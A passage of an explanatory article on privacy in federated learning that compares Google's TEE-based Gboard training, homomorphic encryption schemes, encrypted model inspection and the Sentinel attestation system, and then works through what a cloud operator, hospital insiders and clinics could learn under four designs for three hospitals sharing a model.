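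To prevent rollbacks, Google stores each program's progress in the same database as the decryption keys. The database exists only in the memory of a group of TEEs, so an operator who restarted them all to erase the record would erase the keys too. If a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't go back further, because it would then release the model from round 200 a second time with different noise.

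Google can still see which uploads each round uses, though not their contents. Cheu and colleagues say the design does not rule out leaks through message lengths, timing or memory access patterns, and assumes that Google and the chip makers do not collude. Outsiders also cannot verify that the key service deletes expired keys on time.

A larger concern is that Google runs the hypervisor and owns the building, so it has the access that the recent attacks on AMD and Intel servers require. If Google, or a government with power over it, broke the hardware's protections, it would get the training data itself, which the old system never collected. The new system therefore protects users better than the old one if Google doesn't attack its own hardware, but worse if it does.

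The change improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. The program has all the uploads before training starts, so it can spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible, which reduces the noise needed. Daly and colleagues compared an English model from the new system with the existing one in a live test on 3.5 million devices per group. Users typed just as fast, and the new model used a third of the privacy budget. By the standard conversion, with δ at one in a million, this is an ε of about 3.7 instead of 6.6. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far, Google has trained only models of up to 10 million parameters this way, which are far smaller than those behind chatbots.

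### Who can decrypt the updates?

With homomorphic encryption, the hospitals encrypt their updates and the server adds them up without decrypting them. The cloud operator and the maker of its chips can't read the updates unless whoever holds the decryption key helps them.

| Who holds the key | Who can read hospital C's update |
|---|---|
| Every hospital has the same key | The server, with help from any one hospital |
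| A separate company | The server and that company together |
| Each hospital has one share, and decryption takes all three | Nobody, unless C helps |

Splitting the key is the safest of the three, although decryption fails if even one hospital is absent. A malicious server can still trick C into helping to decrypt C's own update by presenting it as the sum, just as it could present the encrypted model as a diagnosis. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) proves that a system needs an honest server if its participants decrypt whatever the server presents. Three hospitals could avoid this problem by exchanging signed copies of their encrypted updates and adding them up themselves, but they would then have little need for the server.

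### Training a model that nobody can read

Even if all goes well, once the sum is decrypted, A and B can subtract their own updates from it to find C's. To prevent this, the hospitals can keep the model encrypted throughout training. Each hospital then trains the encrypted weights on its own readable records. But nobody can then tell whether the model is improving or whether bad data has spoiled it.

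*Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to inspect an encrypted model during training. The server copies the encrypted model and adds noise to the copy, and the participants jointly decrypt the noisy copy. Training continues from the original, so the noise doesn't build up.

The researchers tested this on handwritten characters from 100 people, with five of them taking part in each of 500 training rounds. They compared it with ordinary federated learning in which participants add noise to every update. The table shows the model's error and an estimate of ε. Guessing among the 62 characters would give an error of about 4.1.

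| Noise setting | Noise on every update | Encrypted training, noise only on the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Error 1.00, ε about 9.1 | Error 0.86, ε about 6.0 |
| High | Error 2.37, ε about 7.3 | Error 1.09, ε about 4.3 |

These results are for training without inspections. With low noise and an inspection after every round, the estimated ε was 8.4, only slightly better than without encryption. The estimates are also based on one particular attack, so they are not guarantees, and a stronger attack could raise them.

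Yıldırım and colleagues simulated the encryption, so they did not measure its computational overhead. They cite an earlier system that took up to a week to train one small image model under encryption.

Their main design also assumes that the server doesn't collude with participants. The server chooses the noise, so it could tell A and B what to subtract. As a remedy, all participants, including those who sit out the round, can add their own encrypted noise. But if all but one collude and subtract their noise, the remaining participant is protected only by its own. That noise has 10 percent of the standard deviation that the server's noise would have had if there are 100 participants, and 58 percent if there are three hospitals, so the remedy works better for the hospitals.

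Kanpak and colleagues have each participant fine-tune a public model on its own computer without encryption, then encrypt only the changes to the final layer and upload them once. Nobody ever decrypts the resulting model. A single upload also gives an attacker less information. Kanpak and colleagues cite an attack that, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, found 25.3 percent of a participant's training records by following its updates over many rounds, but only 0.18 percent from a single snapshot.

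The server combines the encrypted layers and uses the result to answer queries. It returns only a label, which only the person who asked can decrypt. On five tasks, the shared model was right 61 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 48 percent for a participant training alone. Its accuracy was 85 to 96 percent of an unencrypted model's. One query took 7 to 29 minutes on a single processor core, or 1 to 4 minutes with a GPU. Those times might be acceptable for a diagnosis, but in the version the researchers tested, all three hospitals would have to be online for every query. This version also protects the model only against participants and servers that follow the protocol.

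### Proving that a participant ran the agreed code

Participants can also use attestation to prove to the server that they ran the agreed training program. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system in which a recorder in the participant's TEE monitors the training program. It logs which parts of the code run and in what order, and checks that nothing changes the loaded data or tampers with the weights and gradients. The TEE signs this record together with the update and a number the server chose for that round. The server rejects the update if anything deviates from the agreed program.

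Sentinel catches an attacker who hijacks a hospital's computer and replaces its update with a poisoned one. In tests with image models, it cut the success rate of such backdoor attacks to zero, compared with more than 97 percent under the robust aggregation rule Krum. Training took 9 to 20 percent longer on small Raspberry Pi computers. But every attack in these tests interfered with the running program, which is what the recorder is designed to detect.

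Attestation cannot show whether the data were genuine and correctly labelled before training. An insider at hospital C could paste a white square onto 50 scans of malignant tumours and label them "benign" before training starts. The agreed program would load these scans and nothing would change them afterwards, so the TEE would sign a valid report even though the shared model would learn the backdoor. Attestation could confirm that C trained on 9,700 records, but not that they came from 9,700 real patients. Scanners could sign their images, but the labels would still depend on the doctors who enter them.

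Zhang and colleagues designed Sentinel against attackers who break in through software, and say that it does not directly defend against physical attacks. A dishonest hospital has physical access to its own computer, so the signed report is better evidence against tampering by an intruder than against tampering by the hospital.

A signed report also doesn't stop a participant from studying the shared model. Preventing this would require keeping the model inside the participants' TEEs as well, which would extend the trust in chip makers to every hospital.

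### The hospitals' project in four designs

Suppose hospitals A, B and C again hold the values 4, 7 and 1, which total 12, for one of the model's weights. In the last design, a program in the TEE adds noise to the total, +2 in this round, so the hospitals receive 14. The table shows what each adversary learns if the operator follows the protocol and leaves the hardware alone.

| Adversary | Plain federation | Secure aggregation | Aggregation in a TEE | TEE with differential privacy |
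|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | 4, 7 and 1 | 12 | Message sizes and times | Message sizes and times |
| Insider at hospital A | A's records, and 8 for B and C together | The same | The same | A's records, and 10 instead of 8 |
| Hospitals A and B together | C's value, 1 | The same | The same | 3 instead of 1 |
| Clinic using the finished model | Answers that may reveal whether a scan was in the training data | The same | The same | Answers that reveal less about any one scan |

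The first three designs produce the same model, so they differ only in how well they protect data from the cloud operator. Hospitals that worry mainly about one another or the clinics gain nothing by moving the server into a TEE unless they also add noise.

An operator who doesn't follow the protocol can learn more. With secure aggregation, the operator can get C's value of 1 by sending A and B a sabotaged model, unless the hospitals compare the models they received. In both TEE designs, an operator who breaks the hardware sees the hospitals' values of 4, 7 and 1. Differential privacy doesn't help in that case, because the operator can read the values before the program adds the noise.

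The last design works best if the hospitals send gradients after every training step. Each hospital limits the size of every scan's gradient, as usual in differentially private training, and sends the sum to the TEE. This protects C's patients even if A and B ignore the limit and share everything they know. If each hospital instead added enough noise to protect itself, the standard deviation of the total noise would be about 1.7 times as large. The guarantee covers individual scans, not whole hospitals, so A and B might still discover that C treats mostly children.

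In all four designs, an insider can read the files at their own hospital and send false updates, which are hardest to trace under secure aggregation. A clinic that queries the finished model can still use the answers to copy it.

The last design would give the hospitals a less accurate model. Each round of Gboard's training averages data from 6,500 devices. With the same amount of noise, an average over the hospitals' 400 scans would be about 16 times noisier. Each scan would also be used in every round, whereas each phone took part in at most three of the 5,000 rounds for one of Google's models. The hospitals would therefore need even more noise or far fewer rounds.
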